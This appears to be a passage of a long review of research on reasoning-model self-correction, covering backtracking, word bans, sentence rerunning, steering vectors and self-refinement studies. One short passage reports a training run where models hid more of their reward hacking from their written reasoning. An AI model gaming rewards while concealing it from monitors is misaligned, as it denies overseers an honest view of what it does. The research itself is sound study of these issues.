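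Without a checker, a system can submit the most common answer. This works when wrong answers are scattered, but not when one mistake is more common than the right answer. On MATH, the accuracy of voting over Llama's answers stayed near 43%, even with enough attempts to include a right answer for 98% of the problems. Voting also gave the direct Countdown model about the same accuracy as a single attempt, partly because a puzzle can have several correct solutions that split the vote. Language models are also unreliable checkers. A third of the wrong answers on Math500 were judged correct by at least six of the eight models Iyengar tested.

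A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a blinded audit in which only a small fraction of the selected solutions with correct answers had defensible derivations.

A backtracking model also needs to recognise success, and it has to reject dead ends along the way. In the Countdown records, it compares each final result with the target, which uses part of its computing budget, while the direct model's checks use none of its budget.

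### Repeated answers from reasoning models

The models in the Harvard experiment were tiny, and each handled only one game. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison using Qwen3, R1-Distill and Gemini 2.5 models. In one condition, the models solved each mathematics or programming problem several times independently. In the other, they were given one or more of their previous solutions before each new attempt. Independent attempts gave better results when the number of solutions was the same.

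Choosing among the sequential solutions in the same way did not close the gap. Long prompts did not seem to be the cause either, since adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems unchanged. The main difference was that models tended to repeat themselves when they could see their earlier work. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same faulty argument in its seventh and eighth solutions, and both times answered 147 instead of 735.

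On programming problems, Gu and colleagues also showed the models the errors from every test, including hidden tests. Sequential attempts then caught up with independent ones for two of the three models. However, this comparison did not hold computation equal. Models reasoned for less time when they could see earlier solutions, so a sequential solution could take less computation than an independent one.

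### A theory of when reflection saves attempts

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) ask in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* how many attempts a model needs if it can learn from its failures. They call this in-context search because the failed attempts stay in the text the model reads as it continues. A solution has up to n steps, with at most W options at each. After a failed attempt, reflection marks one step as wrong, and the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

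The main result rests on these assumptions:

1. From any point on a correct path, the model takes a correct next step with probability at least γ.
2. Once the same first mistake has appeared in m failed attempts, reflection identifies it with probability at least r. Otherwise it marks a later wrong step.
3. Each mark multiplies the odds of the marked step, relative to its unmarked alternatives, by e^(−η), where η measures how strongly the model responds.
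4. The model can restart from earlier points, but never from beyond a step it has marked as wrong.

The search also stops as soon as it produces a correct solution, so the theory, like best-of-n, takes for granted that success is recognisable.

If there is one correct path, the model finds it with probability at least 1 − δ within about this many attempts, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors:

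```
nWm + (nW / (r × η)) × log(1/γ) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ)
```

The theorem's bound on this number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the solution. With independent sampling, a model that gets each step right half the time needs about a million attempts on average for a 20-step solution and about a trillion for a 40-step one.

The advantage depends on finding the first mistake. Wolf and colleagues show that if reflection detects only mistakes in the second half of an n-step solution, the chance of a correct first step may not improve for 2^(n/2) attempts, or about 1,000 when n is 20. Jiang and colleagues had also found in real traces that correcting a later error but not its cause usually led to a new error. Positive feedback on a wrong step can also lower the chance of success by making the model more likely to repeat that step.

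The evidence that real models meet these assumptions is mixed. When Wolf and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to find the first wrong step in simple calculations with one planted error, it often named the right step but sometimes named a later one. However, the request revealed that there was a mistake. Their fourth assumption, about restarts, often fails. They report that models return to lines of reasoning they have already rejected, and that these loops account for many unsuccessful traces.

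They also took traces that a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model had written for AIME 2025 problems, and measured how often the model reached the right answer from various points in them. In successful traces, most self-corrections barely changed this rate, some reduced it, and a few raised it considerably.

### Capital cities and base-7 sums

Other features of a task matter besides depth. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first word of a trace could determine whether an R1-Distill model backtracked. Starting with "Okay" usually led to long traces with repeated checks, while "To" led to short, direct ones. They used this to compare the two styles on questions about capital cities and on arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases.

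Backtracking improved performance on the arithmetic problems by up to 60%. One problem asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. When the 8-billion-parameter model generated its own opening, it made a carrying error and answered 116. When its trace began with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, added them and converted the result back to get 146. It then added the numbers directly in base 7 and again got 146, the correct answer.

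On capital cities, the models did better with short traces. With "The" as the first word, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered that the capital of Greece is Athens. With "Okay", it recalled Athens, considered Thessaloniki, switched between the two several times and settled on Thessaloniki. The model could check the capital only against the same uncertain memory, whereas in base 7 it had a second method for checking the first.

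Without a prescribed first word, the models tended to use the less suitable style for both kinds of question. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, because the first word also changed trace length, by a factor of up to 5.8 on mathematics tests. Some of the gain in arithmetic may come from writing out more of the calculation.

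## Changing the reflection and watching the answer: words, sentences and activations

Nguyen and colleagues changed one word at the start of a trace, and the rest of the trace changed with it. Interventions like this are a better way to measure the value of reflection than counting reflective words, because models tend to reflect when an attempt is going badly. For example, "Wait" could help a model even if the model is right in only 40% of the traces that contain the word and 70% of those that don't. To test this, researchers could rerun the traces that contain "Wait" from just before the word, with the word blocked. If the model were then right only 30% of the time, the word was helping. This comparison is fairer because the problem and the earlier working stay the same.

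Researchers have intervened in models' reflection by banning words, replacing single sentences, or altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

### Banning the words

Tsui found that adding "Wait" after a planted mistake led many models to correct it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, instead stopped reasoning models from writing the word.

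Before a model picks a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. A method called NoWait sets the scores of banned tokens so low that the model almost never picks them. The list of banned words came from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME. Its 17 entries include "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "double-check", but also everyday words such as "now", "other" and "any". A program collected every token containing a listed word, and the researchers removed unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Because "know" contains "now" and "many" contains "any", how much ordinary English the models lost depends on which matches the researchers removed.

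The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after the ban, with the change in length in brackets.

| | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

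Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, which each model attempted five times, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers prompted the same models to skip the reasoning altogether, to between 20% and 40% on the 2025 AIME, although a lower token limit may account for some of the drop.

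The ban reduced accuracy more in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that answers questions about images. On average, its output was 49% shorter and its accuracy fell by 3.4 points. On EMMA-mini, the hardest of its four tests, its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%, which is about a fifth fewer correct answers.

Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, also did worse, losing more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 exam. These models had learned to reason by imitating the output of larger ones, whereas Qwen3-32B had gone through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained by imitation depend more on the words that structure the traces they learned from. But these models are also smaller, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of training method.

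Models can still reflect when the words are banned, as Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng also found. In one algebra problem under the ban, Qwen3-32B still rejected a root that didn't fit and checked its answer in both original equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The nearly unchanged scores therefore show that large models don't need the words, but leave open whether they need the checks. Wang and colleagues give example traces containing such checks but don't report how many checks remained under the ban.

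### Blocking only the hesitant "wait"

A more selective approach removes only the reflections that achieve nothing. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) call a reflection self-affirming if it merely confirms what came before, which they say often happens after a correct step.

Their opening example shows that a model can also confirm a wrong answer. The problem is to count the ways to shelve three different mathematics books and five different English books so that each subject stays together. At one point the model confirms 4,320, saying "Yes, that's correct." The right answer is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440. The larger number includes arrangements in which the mathematics books split the English books into two groups.

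Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the reflections in 500 traces, and its labels matched their own about 81% of the time. They found that the reasoning model gave a lower probability to the first word of a self-affirming reflection than to the first word of other reflections. When they reran the trace from such a point, the model sometimes wrote "Wait" and sometimes continued without it. They therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold.

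The table shows changes in accuracy (in points) and in length, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. For each model, the last two columns use the threshold the researchers highlight, which they chose after seeing the results.

| | Accuracy, threshold 0.3 | Length, threshold 0.3 | Accuracy, highlighted threshold | Length, highlighted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.3 | −6.5% | −0.7 (at 0.9) | −18.7% |
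| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.5 | −4.7% | +0.7 (at 0.7) | −14.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.7 | −0.6% | 0.0 (at 0.7) | −11.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 | −2.6% | −0.1 (at 0.7) | −9.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −2.7% | −0.6 (at 0.9) | −8.4% |

According to Liu and colleagues, a threshold of 0.3 or less blocks mostly self-affirming reflections, but the savings at 0.3 are small. Higher thresholds save more but also block many uses of "wait" that the model was fairly sure about. Accuracy still hardly changes, which they attribute to the model's ability to begin a necessary check with another word. Suppressing the checks themselves, as Long and colleagues did, seems to reduce accuracy slightly more.

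### Rerunning a trace from one sentence

A word ban affects the whole trace, so it can't show which reflections matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of one sentence at a time:

1. Cut a trace just before the chosen sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. Record the final answers.
2. Discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning as the original. The rest show what happens without the sentence.
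3. Cut the trace just after the chosen sentence, and again record the answers from 100 continuations. These show what happens with it.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

The comparison uses a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

```
importance = Σ p(a) × log( p(a) / q(a) ),  summed over all answers a

p(a) = share of continuations without the sentence that end in a
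q(a) = share of continuations with the sentence that end in a
```

Suppose a model has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and is right 50% of the time without a particular sentence. The sentence scores 0.22 if adding it raises the success rate to 80%, and also if adding it lowers the rate to 20%. A high score therefore means that the sentence changes the model's answer, for better or worse.

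One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first reasoned toward 20, and as it did so, fewer and fewer continuations ended in the right answer. The success rate jumped when the model's 13th sentence began a conversion to decimal. The model eventually worked out that the number is 419,430 and needs 19 binary digits. Because this conflicted with 20, it rechecked its arithmetic and found the leading zero.

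An older method stops the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer at once. It misses the importance of the 13th sentence, because at that point the model has only chosen a better route and can't yet give the answer. By that method, calculations look most important. Rerunning the trace gives a different ranking:

| Kind of sentence | Example | Effect on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
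| Planning | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." | High |
| Uncertainty, including backtracking | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." | High |
| Recalling facts | "The formula for the area of a circle is…" | Lower |
| Calculating | "Substituting r = 5…" | Lower |
| Checking | "Let me verify." | Low |

The scores, which the paper gives only in charts, agree with what Kang, Long and their colleagues found by reading traces, which is that most checks confirm the answer the model already had. Checks come later in a trace, when less remains open, but their low score isn't simply due to the answer being settled, because Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

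They also looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Some heads concentrate on a few sentences, including those that check, plan or express uncertainty. A sentence can evidently draw a lot of attention without affecting the answer much.

In another trace, a reflection had a strong effect but did not fix the error. The question was how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model counted 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. It had missed one 4 in the units place, so the right answer is 90. It then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", which made several later checks 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. Those checks included recounts of the hundreds and tens places, where its counts were already right, and the trace ended on a wrong answer.

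The evidence comes from 20 traces, one right and one wrong for each of ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave a similar ranking on the same problems. The uncertainty category includes both backtracking and plain expressions of confusion, and Bogdan and colleagues say they did not formally examine error correction. Their results are good evidence that changes of direction affect the answer, but they don't show how often those changes improve it.

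### Triggering backtracking from inside

The third kind of intervention leaves the text alone. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less frequent. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed one for backtracking. They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. The researchers then averaged the activations at the tenth of the model's 32 layers:

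```
v = average activation shortly before a backtrack
    − average activation over all sampled positions

steered activation = activation + strength × v
```

The best vectors came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They worked better than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself, which suggests that whatever leads to a backtrack is present before the model writes "Wait".

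R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Ward and colleagues fed the same traces to the original Llama and computed a second vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Either vector made the fine-tuned model backtrack much more, but neither had this effect on the original Llama, even at high strength.

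The original Llama therefore already responds differently to text that leads up to a backtrack, but this difference doesn't make it backtrack. Fine-tuning may only have had to connect this existing signal to a new behaviour. This might help explain why Gandhi and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to prepare another small Llama model for learning to backtrack.

It is unclear what the direction represents. Projecting the vector onto the model's vocabulary doesn't boost words like "wait", so the direction doesn't simply make those words more likely. It is also present in much of the model's ordinary text, often with no backtrack following, and some backtracks occur without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together. They studied one pair of models and present the result as proof that such a representation can exist in a base model, not as a full account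 of backtracking.

Their measure, the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", also has a weakness, because a model can write these words without backtracking. GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences with "wait" to be real backtracks in unsteered traces, but only 48% at the highest steering strength tested. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of the sentences that the keyword picked out to be real. Adding random noise to the activations also produced more "wait"s, though far fewer than the vector did. The experiment explains where backtracking comes from, but it measured only how often the model backtracked, not whether its answers improved.

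### Text written after the answer is settled

If a model's activations signal a backtrack before the text does, they may also contain the answer before the text states it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this lag in nine open models on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. At each step of a trace, they measured the probability of the correct answer. They treated the model as committed if this exceeded 30%, then checked whether the text had already stated the answer. The activations and the text agreed on only 62% of steps.

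In the most common kind of mismatch, the answer's probability had stopped changing but the text continued. In one problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was asked which of five runners had the highest average speed. The probability of the right name was 97% at the first step, and the model then wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic. Li and colleagues call such steps "confabulated", but they add that the term refers to timing and that the steps may still serve a purpose.

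In 314 instances containing 1,704 of these steps, they found that the committed answer never changed. They take this as evidence that the steps do no real checking, which would sometimes have led to a revision.

But the result follows almost entirely from how the steps were chosen. A step qualified only if it moved the probability of the answer by less than 0.02. The average probability was 0.85, so a typical step left it at 0.83 or more, and no other answer could overtake it. Each instance had five or six such steps on average. Even if every one had lowered the probability by the maximum, the total fall would have been about 0.11. Any step that made the model switch to another answer would have moved the probability further and been excluded from the sample.

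A less circular figure is that 90% of the steps moved the probability by less than 0.001, well under the limit. However, the researchers tracked only the correct answer. In most of these cases the model was already on the right track, so a check had nothing to correct. The figures don't cover what happens when a model has settled on a wrong answer, which is where reflection would be useful.

The logit lens also doesn't always show what a model has worked out. On one problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived that an expression is at least 16, but the measured probability of the answer was still zero. It rose to 1 only at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum is 16. At least in that case, the lens seems to have detected the statement of the answer rather than the reasoning behind it.

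Two interventions give better evidence. In the first, Li and colleagues cut 2,088 traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Its accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut the same trace one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at random. The comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because in each trace they chose the confabulated step where the right answer was most probable. The benefit came mostly from short logic and tracking tasks. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, cutting at the confabulated step rather than a neighbouring one made no difference.

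In the second, they kept the whole trace but replaced the text of one step with text of equal length from another problem. Over 1,733 instances, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which could be chance, while replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. Some of the text written after commitment therefore seems to contribute less than the rest, but the difference is small, and the models evidently did not need most individual steps. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the supposedly empty text did help the models answer correctly there.

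### Backtracking without words

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give.

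Cui and Ye tested the model on 260 multiple-choice questions with 30 passes each, and averaged over 25 orderings of the four options. On a question about how biologists classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". They count a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three passes in a row, another later does the same, and the model finishes on the second. The model backtracked in 32% of cases.

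The paper reports that cases with a backtrack were also 34% more accurate than those without. This is presumably a relative figure. About 52% of backtracks ended on the right answer, so a gap of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at roughly 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative gain of 34% would put them at about 39%.

In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. It abandoned the second closest in 22% and the least close in 6%. Cui and Ye conclude that the model starts with a superficial match and then corrects it. But these shares add up to 100%, so either the model never abandoned a right answer or the table excludes such cases. If it excludes them, the results leave out the harm that backtracking does. With three wrong options, the share expected by chance would also be a third, not the quarter that the paper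 uses.

The higher accuracy is only a correlation, as in the comparisons of traces with and without "Wait", because Cui and Ye did not test whether the model does worse when prevented from backtracking. They did make the questions easier by replacing the plausible wrong options with unrelated ones. The model took 54% more passes to settle when given the original questions than when given the easier versions, so the length of its search depends on the problem.

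Huginn shows that a model can search and reverse course in ways that counting words would miss. In principle, text with no visible backtracking could follow a reversal that the model never wrote down. Most reasoning models, however, have no loop of this kind and carry their work forward by writing tokens and reading them back. That may be changing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a term Huginn's developers also use, though the two designs may differ.

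Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts) became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

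## Self-refinement on request: does a second attempt avoid the first mistake?

Most of those interventions need an open-weight model, but anyone can ask a model to find problems with its finished answer and try again. Researchers were testing this kind of self-refinement before reasoning models existed, and they soon disagreed about whether it works.

### The early dispute

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, then give specific feedback on it and revise it for up to four rounds. They report an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

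GPT-4's score in dialogue rose from 25.4% to 74.6% after it revised its replies. The two figures add up to 100, so they are presumably shares of a head-to-head comparison, which would mean the revised reply won about three times in four. But on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Gains exceeded 5 points only when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

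*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much that outside help matters. In the assisted version, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions as soon as they matched. In the unassisted version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

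| | First answer | Assisted | Unassisted, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The assisted gains need not involve any reflection. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a program that knows the answers replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong choices with a random guess among the remaining options, up to twice per question, the score would rise from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

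The effect of any revision depends on three numbers:

```
accuracy after revision = a − a × s + (1 − a) × r

a = accuracy of the first answers
s = share of right answers that the model spoils
r = share of wrong answers that it repairs
```

If revision stops as soon as the model gives the true answer, the rate at which it spoils right answers (s) is zero, so accuracy can't fall. Otherwise, accuracy rises only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where r is the rate at which the model repairs wrong answers and a is its starting accuracy. A model that starts at 75.9% has to repair wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and a model that starts at 95.5% has to repair them at more than 21 times that rate. A weak model needs a much lower ratio. The small model that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told to reconsider repaired and spoiled answers at the same rate and still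 gained 8 points.

The wording of the request can also make answers worse. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75 when asked what Terry spends in 30 days on two yogurts a day at four for $5. When then prompted to "find problems with your answer", it reported a mistake that wasn't there. With more neutral wording, GPT-4-Turbo lost less accuracy but still did not improve.

Huang and colleagues found two other ways to overstate the benefit. One is a weak first prompt. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model has to write text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with these prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

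Evaluations can overstate the benefit of self-refinement if they ignore the extra responses it uses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K after writing nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### Trick questions with a rule against copying

All of those models predate reasoning models, and Huang and colleagues mostly used questions with one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested newer models on a more open-ended task by asking them to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

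A valid item had to be clear, need only simple mathematics, have one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and not copy or closely resemble a published test item. The models invented questions in one version of the task and found existing trick questions from outside the test in the other. The researchers tested five reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek's reasoning model) and three conventional ones (GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick).

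Each tested model completed eight sessions, four per version, and produced four items per session. Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any judge found a fault. The tested model then explained each failure and wrote three kinds of advice for itself: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. It retried the failed items once with each kind of advice, and once with a plain request to replace them.

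Only 59 of the 256 first items (23%) were valid. After the retries, the average pass rate was 44%. But this design gives the model the same help that Huang and colleagues criticised. The judges picked out the failures, and valid items stayed in the count, so the pass rate could not fall.

The plain retry is a useful control, because it gives the model another attempt without advice. The paper lists how many retries of each kind failed, and subtracting these from the 197 items that needed a retry gives the successes:

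| Retry | Valid items, out of 197 |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 54 (27%) |
| With keywords | 51 (26%) |
| With instructions | 47 (24%) |
| With an explanation | 69 (35%) |

On average, retries with advice succeeded 28% of the time, about as often as plain retries. Explanations may have helped a little, but their advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. Most of the rise from 23% to 44% therefore seems to come from trying again.

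However, retrying helped more when the models had to find questions than when they had to invent them. By the paper's session averages, about 44% of retries succeeded when the models had to find questions, compared with 29% of first attempts. When they had to invent questions, about 13% of retries succeeded, no better than the 17% for first attempts. A regression in the same paper puts the difference between the versions at less than half that size, but in the same direction. A model that learns its chosen riddle is off limits can pick another one it knows, but inventing a question is just as hard the second time.

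### How telling is the 85% figure?

In the paper, models succeeded in 28% of 788 retries after reflection, repeated the same category of failure in 61% and failed in a different way in 11%. Among the 567 retries that failed again, the paper reports that 85.36% repeated the same category of failure.

A high rate of repetition is also expected because a few categories, such as variations on published items, account for most failures. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated the chance rate by drawing second failures at random from all those with the same version of the task and kind of retry. The categories still matched 74.69% of the time. The observed rate of 85% is about 11 points higher, a statistically clear difference but a much less dramatic result than the raw rate.

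Even this excess has other possible explanations. The random draws mixed all eight models, so if one model tends to copy and another tends to write overly complicated sums, each will repeat its own typical failure more often than the mixture would predict, whatever advice it writes. The judges may also have repeated their mistakes. Their labels agreed only moderately with human ones (a kappa of 0.54), and a judge that wrongly labels one item a copy may well mislabel its replacement the same way. Still, useful advice should have pushed repetition below the chance rate, and there is no sign that it did.

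The individual traces leave less room for other explanations. o4-mini chose the puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day, reasoning that it was widely shared and not part of the test, although it is one of the test's best-known items. On the retry, o4-mini gave the same reason and submitted the puzzle again.

Weatherhead and colleagues also report that reasoning models gained less from reflection than other models did. The average gain was 0.036 over 40 sessions for reasoning models and 0.111 over 24 sessions for the others. The difference is 0.3 of an item per session, which could be due to chance given how much the sessions varied. The samples are also smaller than the session counts suggest, because the sessions cover only five reasoning models and three others.

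These averages also don't fit the rest of the paper. They imply an overall gain of about 0.06, but the main result is 0.21. In the table of individual model results, both groups gain about 0.22 on average. The safest reading is that reasoning models had no advantage on this task, not that they did worse.

*RefineBench* (2025) contains 1,000 problems in 11 domains and scores each response against a checklist. Most models gained little from five rounds of unaided revision but improved considerably with guided feedback. Reasoning models kept returning to aspects they had already addressed. Without seeing the checklist, models had trouble telling which items still needed work.

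### Medical exam questions

Corrected mistakes are easier to count when questions have definite answers. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their own reasoning on multiple-choice questions. After each review, the model either accepted its answer or revised it, for up to ten rounds, without being told whether the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after self-review.

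| | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8 → 88.8 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4 → 90.6 | 79.1 → 79.1 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8 → 69.0 | 71.6 → 69.6 |

The largest change is about 15 questions, so any of these changes could be due to chance. Accuracy usually settled after a few rounds, and further rounds did not reliably improve it.

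GPT-4o accepted its first answer unchanged on more than 85% of the questions in each set. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, so it must have accepted nearly half of the wrong ones, if not more. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a model that has misread the evidence in an abstract will probably misread it again. Neither model tested is a reasoning model, and both are now old.

### A checklist every three steps

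*ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) required models to review their work every three steps, rather than after a complete answer as in the studies above. Each review followed a five-point checklist covering progress, consistency, assumptions, direction and the next decision. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B each worked on 60 problems, ten from each of six areas, including AIME mathematics, logic, financial tables and household planning.

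The checklist changed one wrong answer to another wrong answer in one of the 60 Qwen runs, and changed no answers in the 60 Llama runs. With so few runs, the true rate of changed answers could be as high as 9% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. We can learn little from the Llama result about what reflection would have done, because 85% of the Llama runs contained no proper checklist.

Qwen usually filled in the checklist, but in an audit of 100 of its reflections, 90 were boilerplate, such as "On track toward the goal." The share of its traces counted as containing a contradiction rose from 10% to 52% when the checklist was added to an otherwise similar prompt. *ReFlect* treats this rise as better detection, but the boilerplate includes the line "No contradictions with earlier steps", so the measure may just be picking up the word "contradictions".

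The checklist also had drawbacks. Llama fell into repetitive loops in 23% of its runs and ran out of space in 25%. Neither model solved any of its ten AIME problems with the checklist, while one model solved one and the other solved two without it.

In a larger comparison on 300 problems, the two models averaged 26.9% when they answered directly and 27.2% with three rounds of *Self-Refine*, which used about four times as many tokens. Fan Huang's system, also called ReFlect, reached 48.8% with about as many tokens as a direct answer. This program sorts problems by type and sends each one to a suitable tool, such as a Python calculation.

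That gain is real but has little to do with a model checking itself. The system scored 28.9% before the last two tools were added, and those tools account for nearly all of the remaining 20 points. One tracks the state of the house in the planning tasks, and the other ensures that software patches are properly formatted. About 14 of the 20 points come from the patches, which the scoring credits for their format whether or not they fix the bug.

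*ReFlect* also reports that models accept at least 76% of wrong answers, whatever method they use to check. But one of the checks had access to the true answer and still had an error rate of 87%, which is implausible for a working check. The measure may mostly reflect how few answers were fully right in the first place.

### Review in a fresh session

Tsui found that models correct a user's mistakes more readily than their own, which suggests moving the review to a new conversation. Song Tae-Eun tested this in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, in three separate runs.

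Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
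| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, concluded that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdraws most of that claim in the revised version. The records for one run of the single same-session review looked unreliable, because 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Without that run, the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review is no longer significant (p = 0.26), but its lead over a second review in the same session is significant (p = 0.004).

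A single review scored nearly the same in a fresh session as in the original one. This is the most important comparison for self-correction because the model gets one look in both cases. The evidence supports only the advice not to ask for a second review in the same conversation. Even that is uncertain, because the model replied in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the others, which could have affected both the reviews and the automatic scoring. The model missed more than 70% of the planted errors under every condition, and the experiment did not test whether it could fix the ones it found.

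### Training a model to judge its own answers

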